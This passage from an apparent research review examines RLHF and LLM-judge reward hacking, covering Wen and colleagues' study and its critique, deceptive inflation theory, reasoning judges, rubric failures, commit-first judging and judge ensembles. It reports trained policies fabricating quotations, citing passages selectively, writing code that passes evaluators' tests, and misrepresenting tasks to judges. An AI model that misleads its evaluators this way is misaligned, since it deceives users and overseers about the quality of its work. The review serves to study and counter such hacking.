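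The programming task uses APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot, they had noticed that people checking programs wrote only two or three simple tests. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts. But this reward only imitates how people check code, so the programming experiment involves no learned judge and no human preferences.

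The policies were small models that are now old, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. To evaluate them, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The readers could see the passage but had only three minutes to decide, while most people would need about 15 minutes to read all of it. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests.

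### Wrong answers that people accept

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. The evaluators' verdicts changed a lot.

| | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
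| False-positive rate, before and after RLHF | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The false-positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, about 100 per experiment, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two options is worse than chance, partly because the scoring counted "not sure" as a rejection.

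Evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's code and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the experiment, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible ones don't account for the result.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and the false-positive rate rose far less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, this reward did not encourage the policy to improve its arguments, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure.

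The reading policy already invented evidence before RLHF, but sometimes that evidence was irrelevant or nonsensical. After RLHF, its fabrications were more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because the fabricated evidence "directly states that Park's disguise was so good". The trained policy also quoted real passages selectively. Asked whether the Belphins in a story were robots or aliens, it quoted lines that seemed to support the wrong answer, aliens, and convinced an evaluator who could see the story. Its arguments were also more consistent, whereas before RLHF an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other.

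After training, wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, usually three to five, while earlier wrong programs typically failed the first. They were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests. One such program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the official ones. The program it replaced had passed 58% of the official tests, and the evaluator had easily caught its error.

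A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, did little better than guessing on this model, although the same method had detected deliberately planted bad code almost perfectly in another. One possible reason is that this model's internal activity did not represent its mistakes as mistakes, in which case a probe could not detect them.

### What the critics found in the code

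Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first reran the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. They got the same pattern, as the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But they found that a trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Before RLHF, the policy already answered B 88.5% of the time.

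One explanation is in the code, which cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the policy. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the question, it judged that about 86 to 88% did not. Without that information, a policy can do little better than guess an answer and make the best case for it.

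The reward model had less information, because it received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, not the story. The task-specific version was also trained on examples without the story. Even an excellent judge could not have told from these inputs whether a quotation was real, so a policy could make one up without penalty.

These omissions are hard to spot in the paper. An appendix table leaves the passage out of the listed inputs for both the reward model and the policy, even though the policy saw part of it.

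The programming experiment had milder problems. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. The critics suggest the limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder for people to check, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before answering, whereas the original had it answer first and then justify its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, and the reward rose too. In the original, accuracy went from about 52% to 50%.

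Because they had made several changes at once, the full story might not have been the one that mattered. So they ran an ablation, an experiment that undoes one change to see what it contributed. They kept the new model and the new prompts, but shortened the policy's story again and hid it from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the policy clearly needed the full story to learn the task, but the hacking did not come back.

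This result is a problem for both sides. The critics had blamed the hacking on the missing text, but no hacking occurred in this experiment even though the text was missing. Something else they changed must have been enough to remove the hacking, and they did not test whether it was the model or the prompts. They argue that the original result looks fragile either way, because it disappears with a slightly newer model or slightly more realistic instructions.

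One candidate is a quotation checker. The policy and the reward model both received new prompts, modeled on Khan and colleagues' study, which explained that the system would mark each quotation as verified or unverified against the story. If the checker stayed on during the ablation, the reward model still had some information about the truth without the story, and the policy no longer gained reward by inventing quotations.

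Chandna and colleagues defined hacking as a reward that rises while accuracy falls. The original claim was that people approve more answers while accuracy stays flat, so a policy stuck near chance could still have been learning to argue better for its guesses. Only a human study could show whether it was, and they did not run one. They also tested only one of the three experiments, because each run needed eight expensive processors for about three days and their academic budget allowed no more.

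The same gap affects the successful run. The policy was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody knows how convincing those errors were. If the false-positive rate had risen as it did in the original experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2%, wrong answers that people accept would still have fallen from 24% of all answers to 20%, because the policy gave fewer wrong answers. Users would be slightly better off overall, even though they would catch a smaller share of the mistakes.

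### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately used a flawed reward to imitate evaluators who lack the time to check a long article. They pointed out that earlier research on supervision also withheld the text from judges. They said that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They also stressed that they never prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that the deception of human evaluators was unintended, because those evaluators differ considerably from the flawed reward model.

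The point about explicit rewards is correct and answers a charge that the behavior was planted, but it doesn't answer the charge that the set-up was unrealistic. The paper presents its method as a standard RLHF pipeline, while the reply calls the work a "model organism", meaning a system built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. Model organisms are useful, but they can't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

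The comparison with hurried evaluators is only partly convincing. The readers in the study had three minutes with the passage, so they could search it for a suspicious quotation, while the reward model had nothing to search. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study had not read the whole story either, but they could verify quotations with a tool and, in the debates, read an opponent's arguments.

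### What survives

Whatever was wrong with the training, the human results still count as a demonstration. The evaluators were real people with a financial reason to be right, and they accepted far more wrong answers after the policy was trained. The result is more interesting because the policy trained against a judge that couldn't see the text, yet learned arguments that also worked on people who could.

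This evidence does not support the general claim about RLHF. On the reading task, the policy could rarely learn to answer correctly, so its flat accuracy is weak evidence about what happens when it can. The control trained on true correctness did improve, which suggests that the reward model also limited the policy, but this doesn't make the set-up typical. The programming result is stronger evidence, though its reward, based on two easy tests, is cruder than most developers would use.

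Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that commercial systems trained on users' reactions have already learned to do so. But they doubt that the study shows much about training on paid annotators' judgments, where the size of the effect remains an open question.

### Whether the judge has to be ignorant

The exchange leaves open whether policies exploit judges mainly because the judges lack information they need. That question is more useful than who was right about one experiment, because if the answer is yes, developers can fix much of the problem by providing that information.

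There is a theoretical reason to expect trouble from missing information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze an evaluator who sees only part of what a policy did and fills in the rest with beliefs. Let $s$ be what happened, $O(s)$ what the evaluator sees, $G$ the true value of an outcome, and $B(s' \mid O(s))$ the probability that the evaluator gives to outcome $s'$. RLHF then trains the policy to maximize

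$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

which is how good the result looks, given what the evaluator can see.

Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and that a user who sees no error message is 80% confident of success. An assistant that fails openly scores 0, and one that fails and hides the error scores 0.8. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. An assistant that succeeds quietly also scores 0.8. If it shows a long log that proves the success, and the user's wasted time lowers the score by 0.1, it scores 0.9, so training favors including the log. They call this overjustification. They prove that when the policy favored by RLHF is worse than the best possible one, it must be doing at least one of the two. The proof assumes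 that comparisons are unlimited and that observations depend only on what happened.

In the reading experiment, the hidden error is a fabricated quotation. An ideal evaluator who knew exactly how often the policy fabricates could discount its quotations and eliminate the gap. A frozen reward model can't do this, because the policy's behavior changes during training and the reward model is not updated to match.

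So missing information can be enough to make a judge exploitable, but it isn't necessary. Zhou's judges saw the entire arithmetic problem, which they could solve with reasoning turned on, and still accepted convincing wrong answers. Wang's judges also saw everything, and the more capable ones were fooled to a lesser degree, so a judge's ability matters as well as the information it has.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) has the cleanest measurement of how much it helps to give the judge the reference answer. Yue and Vance trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The same Qwen judge graded them either with or without the reference answer. A correct answer scored 100 points, "I don't know" scored 50, and a wrong answer scored 0. The table gives the average true score on new questions from PopQA,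 one of the datasets they used.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 80.7 |
| Judge alone | 65.5 | 81.7 |
| Same judge, shown the reference answer | 72.6 | 85.9 |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 |

Training with the judge achieved almost nothing when the judge worked without the reference answer. It accepted 70 to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, so the models trained with it learned to answer every question. When the same judge had the reference answer, training with it worked as well as training with the answer key.

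A developer without reference answers might try to compensate by making the judge stricter. Yue and Vance did this by raising the judge's threshold until it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the capitals of former states that it had named correctly before, such as Rome for the Roman Empire. When "I don't know" was blocked, it got 94% of those refused capitals right. The judge had rejected eleven correct answers about capitals of former states among 750 training questions, and Llama had generalized from them. Llama did not lose these answers when the judge was given the reference answer.

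When a judge was ignorant of particular facts, models memorized the wrong answers it rewarded, but little of this carried over to new questions. The form of an answer did carry over, and when a grader rewarded long answers, models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Inventing a quotation to support a claim is closer to a matter of form than to a factual mistake, since a model can do it on any topic. The prosecutors in Wei and colleagues' Old Bailey game fit this pattern, since they went on to fabricate as house sellers and nutritionists.

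### How often judges can check

We don't have a good count of how many real judges lack the information they need, but evidence on citations suggests that many people can't or don't check them. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed users' choices between chatbots that search the web. Users favored answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped almost as much as ones that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. These users could have followed the links, so the problem in this case was a lack of effort rather than a lack of information.

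Users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations, and the number of citations influenced them less. This may be because they knew the literature. A reward model trained on their choices would have better labels, but it would still need some way to tell relevant citations from irrelevant ones.

LLM judges often can't open the sources an answer cites. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that the judges used to grade answers to two collections of scientific questions, one of them *SciArena*, could not search for the cited work. All four judges still preferred answers with more diverse citations, and more strongly than people did. The simulated jurors and shoppers in experiments on persuasion rewards had no access to the sources either. The reading experiment's reward model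 was an extreme case of this limitation.

*RLHS* (2025) tested a method for training AI consultants in which evaluators rate advice only after seeing a simulation of what happens when the user follows it. In three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, this produced more useful advice than immediate ratings did, and users remained satisfied. The method works best when the consequences are simple enough to simulate. A shopper soon finds out whether a television has the promised feature, but an evaluator of an argument about rent control would have to wait years for the outcome, and economists might still disagree about what caused it.

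## The view that stronger judges solve the problem

Most of the judges that policies have exploited had obvious faults. Many had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, which is very small by the standards of late 2026. Zhou's ordinary judge had at most 256 tokens, or about 200 words, to give its verdict. Other judges had vague instructions, or read the policy's answer before attempting the question themselves. Optimists blame these faults for the hacking and think developers can fix them all by using a bigger model, letting it reason, giving it precise instructions and having it work out its own answer first.

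Results on short factual questions support this view. Yue and Vance's small judge achieved almost nothing without reference answers. They also tried Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far more capable model, under the same conditions. On PopQA, the two students trained with Sonnet scored 72.8 and 84.2, compared with 71.4 and 83.7 for students trained with the answer key. On the other two datasets, the students trained with Sonnet scored between one point lower and five points higher than those trained with the answer key.

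The comparison slightly favors Sonnet, because an answer also counted as correct if Sonnet accepted it in a later audit, though human annotators agreed with the audit on 93% of items. A frontier model can also answer most factual questions of this kind, so using Sonnet as the judge was close to using an answer key. The benefit of a stronger judge is less clear when a question has no factual answer.

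### Letting the judge reason

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested reasoning judges on everyday chatbot requests. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate it, using about 164,000 examples that it had scored from 0 to 9.

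The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold-standard judge's written reasoning along with its score. They then practiced by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the gold-standard score and $\hat{s}$ is the judge's own. A judge that is one point off loses about 1% of the reward, and one that is three points off loses 11%. Finally, the researchers trained policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold-standard judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

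The table compares how well some of the judges did on a fixed test with what happened to the policies trained against them. Agreement is given as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Policies' final gold-standard scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the gold-standard judge | 0.90 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 0.85 | Low |
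| 4B, reasoning, after imitating the gold standard's reasoning | 0.86 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, after imitating the gold standard's reasoning | 0.89 | High |

A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with the gold standard would pick the second judge and end up with a policy that exploits it. Policies trained against that judge earned high scores from it while their gold-standard scores collapsed. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the collapse and let gold-standard scores peak higher, but neither they nor a penalty for drifting from the starting policy prevented it. The 4-billion-parameter judge that had imitated the gold standard's reasoning agreed with the gold standard less than either 14-billion-parameter judge did, yet policies trained against it finished with high gold-standard scores.

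A fixed test probably misses this because it contains ordinary answers, while a policy in training adapts its text to the judge. Lyu and colleagues saw something similar with judges that mark answers against a reference. They compared a judge that was 98% accurate on a fixed test with the model it was built from, which was 93% accurate. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. Conversely, *Checking the Checkers* cites a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies.

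Liu and colleagues read the outputs behind the high scores in the last two rows and found that the policies had learned to deceive the gold-standard judge, so the scores do not support the optimists. The gold-standard scores had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. By the end, a trained Llama policy had stopped doing what users asked and was misrepresenting the task to the judge and claiming that its answers were good. All 100 outputs that the researchers inspected followed this strategy. The judge was already under instructions to mark down text written to win a high score, and stronger warnings did not help.

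The outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the experiment. GPT-4.1 is the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On creative writing, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy won about 90% of comparisons, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. It won only 39% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, came within two points of o3 on both sets of prompts. Policies that started from Qwen models did worse on the benchmark.

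A likely explanation is that the reasoning judges had learned to reproduce the gold-standard judge's reasoning, including its blind spots, so the same outputs earned undeserved high scores from both. This is harder for a developer to detect than ordinary hacking. A second, stronger judge would have exposed the hacking of the non-reasoning judges, but it also gave high scores to the outputs that exploited the reasoning judges, as did a public benchmark.

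This result does not settle whether reasoning judges can work as training targets. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 date from 2025, and current models may not score these outputs highly. A developer who read a handful of the outputs would have noticed the problem immediately. The gains before the sudden rise may have been genuine, in which case stopping training early would have kept them. The paper reports testing the drift penalty only with a non-reasoning judge, although the penalty should discourage such strange text.

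### Spelling out the criteria

If the instructions are too vague, a developer can give the judge a rubric. The reward is then the weighted share of the rubric's criteria that the answer meets. Rubrics help an untrained judge. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, rubrics raised a 14-billion-parameter model's agreement with the gold standard from 0.42 to 0.61.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Scale AI, distinguishes two ways a rubric can fail. The judge can misapply it, giving an answer credit for something it doesn't contain, or the rubric can omit something that matters. To separate the two, the researchers had a panel of three outside judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) grade the policies' answers both with and without the rubric.

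One study trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 steps, it checked the criteria that the training judge newly credited the policy with meeting, and counted a credit as wrong if all three members of a panel rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% on medicine and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medicine and between 19% and 28% on science, with no upward trend.

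The results were similar on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21% to 29% and then fell to 28%, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 32% and stayed there. So a stronger judge removed most of the first fault.

The two judges had seemed more alike beforehand, when their F1 scores against human experts' verdicts were about 0.75 for the weak judge and 0.80 for the strong one. The panel members scored between 0.79 and 0.81, about the same as the strong judge, so the panel may have been mistaken about some of the credits counted as wrong.

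Both judges also made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, though the weak judge made about seven times as many. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, and accepted related points in place of the required ones. A judge of arguments that made these errors would credit a policy with answering an objection that the policy had only mentioned.

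The second fault remained with the stronger judge. After a policy was trained with that judge on medical questions, the panel preferred its answers on 86% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.1 points higher for completeness but 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 2.9 lower for conciseness and 1.0 lower overall. Its answers had almost tripled in length.

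The researchers suggest that this happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. A longer answer meets more criteria of the first kind, but each extra claim could be wrong.

The 78% figure probably overstates the problem, because the panel's instructions for judging without the rubric, though sensible, penalized the trained policy's particular weaknesses. They listed conciseness as a dimension of quality and said that a long answer with several errors should score below a short, accurate one. On HealthBench's questions, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.2 points. A stronger training judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.3 points to about 1 on medicine, and from 1.7 to 0.3 on science.

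An obvious next step is to add negative criteria, which penalize errors and padding. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions these, along with rubrics that change during training, among the measures that can help. The Scale AI researchers point out that it is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it might mislead. Some negative criteria are also hard to apply. It is easy to add "the figures are true" to a rubric for arguments about rent control, but the judge can apply that criterion reliably only if it can determine whether the figures are true.

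The study also found a way to tell when a policy has stopped improving without asking a better judge. The researchers showed the policy the rubric, collected the answers it wrote, and measured how probable the same policy found those answers when it could not see the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\big]$$

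where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The value is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four main runs it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of the run. A developer could therefore use it to stop near the top of the curve. It measures progress only on what the rubric asks for, so it can't detect an omission.

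### Making the judge answer first

The third repair is for judges that are misled by the candidate answer. Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the candidate if uncertain. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing, and to accept the candidate only if the two matched. The judge was the same model and could still see the candidate, but its false-positive rate fell to 1.2%. A Llama judge given the same procedure accepted 3.5%.

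In the problem about Randy's pictures, for example, a judge that reads a tidy solution ending in 31 may well accept it. If the judge has to write its own total first, it will probably write 41, which doesn't match the solution's answer.

Other work also suggests that candidate answers sway judges. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's ability to answer a question was only weakly related to its ability to judge someone else's answer, mainly because the answer influenced the verdict. All 11 judges were too lenient, accepting on average between 11 and 22 percentage points more answers than were correct. When the judges used their own answers as a reference, the correlation between the two abilities rose by 0.35 on average. Warning a judge may help less. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined how far an earlier score pulls a judge's own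 score towards it. In the one case where the study tested remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the pull.

Committing first also comes with a guarantee, which Zhou calls the independence bound. Let $g$ be the correct answer, $a$ a wrong candidate, and $S$ the answer that the judge commits to without any influence from $a$. The judge accepts only if $S = a$. Since $a$ is wrong, this can happen only if the judge's own answer is wrong too, so

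$$\text{FPR} = P(S = a) \;\le\; P(S \ne g) = 1 - c$$

where $c$ is the share of these problems that the judge solves correctly. Zhou's judge solved 93%, which limits its false-positive rate to 7%. The measured rate was lower because the judge has to make the *same* mistake as the policy. A policy could learn which mistakes the judge tends to make and copy them, but on a given set of problems that would take it only as far as the limit. An ordinary judge has no such limit, and its false-positive rate can climb all the way to 100%. However, $c$ covers only the problems that the policy gets wrong. If training leaves the policy failing mainly on problems that the judge can't solve either, $c$ falls and the limit rises.

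Zhou also uses the bound to test whether the judge solved the problems independently. A judge that did so could accept at most 7% of wrong answers, but this one accepted 72%, so Zhou concludes that the candidate was influencing it. Another possible explanation is that the judge never solved the problems. The ordinary judge had 256 tokens for its scores and explanation, and the same model gets only 20–30% of these problems right when it has to answer without reasoning. In a later experiment with a Gemma policy, the judge that solved the problems itself was allowed to reason and had 2,048 tokens. Some of the benefit of committing to an answer first may therefore come from letting the judge work through the arithmetic.

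Zhou's training reward used a stricter version in which the judge solves the problem before seeing the candidate. Over three training runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, whereas the ordinary judge ended up accepting 89%. The policy did not learn to mislead the judge, but its accuracy stayed flat, so it didn't learn arithmetic either. These runs do not show whether a judge that solves the problem with the candidate in view would also resist exploitation during training. A policy might learn to influence that judge's answer, so hiding the candidate is safer.

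### When the judge can't solve the problem

A judge that commits to its own answer first accepts a correct answer only if it found that answer itself. If it solves 30% of problems, it will reject about 70% of correct answers. If the policy shares its mistakes, it could also accept up to 70% of wrong answers, and at that rate it would be more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one.

Zhou's coding experiment shows this. The table gives the judge-truth gap, in percentage points, when each Qwen3 judge picks the best of 16 programs.

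| Judge | Ordinary | Committing first | Committing to a complete program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| 4B | not reported | 30.8 | not reported |
| 8B | 37.8 | 22.7 | 23.1 |
| 14B | not reported | 22.5 | 19.7 |

The smallest judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, and committing to them made its choices worse. The larger judges benefited, but a gap of about 20 points remained even for the 14-billion-parameter judge. Two correct programs rarely look alike, so in the main version the judge sketched a solution and then decided whether the candidate was right. The independence bound does not apply to this version because it requires exact matching.

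This remedy requires a capable solver, which limits where it is useful. In the arithmetic experiment, the same model could be both a poor policy and an excellent judge because only the judge was allowed to reason. If the policy can also reason and still usually fails, a judge that usually succeeds has to be a better model. A developer can therefore use this method to train a small model with a large one, but not to train the best available model on problems it can't yet solve.

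When a model usually finds the right answer, a separate judge may be unnecessary. Yue and Vance rewarded students for giving the answer that had been most common among their own samples before training, and for abstaining when those samples disagreed. This is the simplest form of committing first. On average, it came within 0.2 points of the result from using the answer key, with no labels or judge.

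### What a judge of arguments could commit to

Matching is a bigger obstacle for arguments, because a judge can't reject an essay just for differing from its own. The judge could commit to a conclusion, for example that rent control reduces the supply of housing, and accept only arguments that agree. But Zahraei and colleagues found that judges favor conclusions they already believe, and this would make that bias a rule. The judge would accept bad arguments for the right conclusion, and if its conclusion were wrong, it would reject any argument that showed this.

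The judge could instead write its own argument and use that as a reference. Lin and colleagues included writing among their tasks, and judges were most lenient there, accepting answers at a rate 23 to 36 points too high. But a conclusion can have many sound arguments, so a mismatch with the reference is weak evidence that an argument is bad. Deciding whether two essays make the same point also takes judgment, which a policy can learn to influence.

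Another possibility is for the judge to commit to its criteria in advance. *RM-R1* (2025) describes a judge that first classifies each task, then solves it before comparing the answers if it is a reasoning problem, or writes and justifies a rubric before evaluating if it is general conversation. Zhou also suggests committed rubrics, but leaves them to future work. If the judge writes its criteria before it sees the argument, the policy can't tilt them towards its own strengths. However, the judge still has to decide whether the argument meets each criterion, and its criteria may omit something important. *Checking the Checkers* reports that policies trained with rubrics written without a reference answer did worse on HealthBench, scoring 32.0 compared with 35.9.

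Committing to facts looks more promising. Suppose an argument says that rents rose because the vacancy rate had fallen to 2.1%. Another model could turn that premise into a question with a short answer, such as what the vacancy rate was, and leave out the figure. The judge could then look up the answer before reading the argument. The independence bound would apply to each figure separately, so a judge that finds the right figure 90% of the time would accept at most 10% of invented ones.

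But it would also reject 10% of the true figures. If every figure has to pass and the judge's errors are independent, an argument with five true figures fails 41% of the time. A policy could improve its chances by citing fewer figures or only well-known ones, much as Yue and Vance's students stopped naming capitals that a strict judge had doubted. Even when every figure is right, the judge still has to decide whether the fall in vacancies explains the rise in rents, and it has no short answer to check that against.

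## Combining several judges

A developer who can't find one judge that is good enough can use several. Some of the flaws a policy exploits are specific to the judge it trains against, such as a bias toward bulleted summaries. An argument that exploits such a flaw should get an ordinary score from the other judges, so if the reward depends on all of them, exploiting one judge raises it only a little.

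### Rules for combining scores

Suppose $k$ judges give an argument the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$. The three most common rules for turning these into one reward are

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i \qquad\qquad \min_i r_i \qquad\qquad \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

Three ways to combine the scores of several judges are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the judges only accept or reject, taking the minimum means accepting an argument only when every judge accepts it.

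Suppose three judges each give two arguments about rent control a score out of 10. Argument A cites an invented study, which raises its score from two of the judges but not the third. Argument B cites no study.

| | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument A | 9, 9, 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Argument B | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mean ranks A first, and the other two rules rank B first. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 instead of 0.5, A scores 6.2 and wins again. The drawback of the cautious rules is that they would penalize A just as much if the study were real and the third judge mistaken. If a third argument fooled all three judges and scored 8 from each, every rule would rank it first.

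The scores also need a common scale. A judge trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores, so each judge can end up with its own zero point. If one judge scores everything five points lower than the rest, the minimum is nearly always that judge's score and the others have little influence. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

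### The first tests, on near-copies

The early experiments used judges that are tiny by current standards. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five proxy judges instead of one. All five started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons, which a 7-billion-parameter gold model had labeled. They differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. Another version of the experiment flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

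With best-of-N sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles finished with gold scores about 30% higher than single judges did on average, or about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. The gold score never started to fall under the minimum or the disagreement penalty, and it fell under the mean only when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced the fall in the gold score, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting policy eliminated it. A single judge needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which prevented much of the improvement. Four or five judges gave most of the benefit.

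This set-up favoured ensembles because the wrong labels were random, so they didn't bias the judges towards any particular kind of bad answer. Labels from human raters who like invented statistics would bias all five judges towards answers that contain them.

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, trained a more varied set of judges on human preferences. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 judges for each task and model size. The judges were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two judges with different pretraining each picked the best of the same 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time.

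The researchers then compared single judges with ensembles of five. In one test, the largest judges selected summaries of Reddit posts by best-of-N sampling. The selected summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single judge, 87.3% with five judges that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that were pretrained separately. The order was the same in reinforcement learning, where the measured score often fell late in training with single judges, less often with shared pretraining, and rarely with separate pretraining. The evaluator in these comparisons was a larger model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the judges' errors. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which was not trained on those preferences, showed more hacking.

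Even when the judges were pretrained separately, policies learned ways to get high scores from all of them. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in a helpful assistant's training data, but about half of its answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the judges rewarded quality, but became shorter and omitted numbers when the judges rewarded factual accuracy, presumably because a summary that makes fewer claims makes fewer false ones.

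Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates are high for cases near the boundary between good and bad answers, but too low for text far from anything in its training data. Optimization can lead a policy to produce such text, and the judges may all extrapolate to it in the same wrong direction.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Judges from different developers should differ more than near-copies do. One way to measure how much they differ is to correlate their errors. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging them steadies the verdict as much as averaging

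$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With $\rho$ at zero, nine judges are worth nine, and with $\rho$ at 1 they are worth one. However many judges a developer adds, the value never exceeds $1/\rho$.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, a small version of what a judge of arguments does. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and their most common answer counted as correct.

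The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could not raise that figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and a panel of independent judges, even with access to the correct labels.

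Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But Kohli's comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8, so ambiguity can't explain them all.

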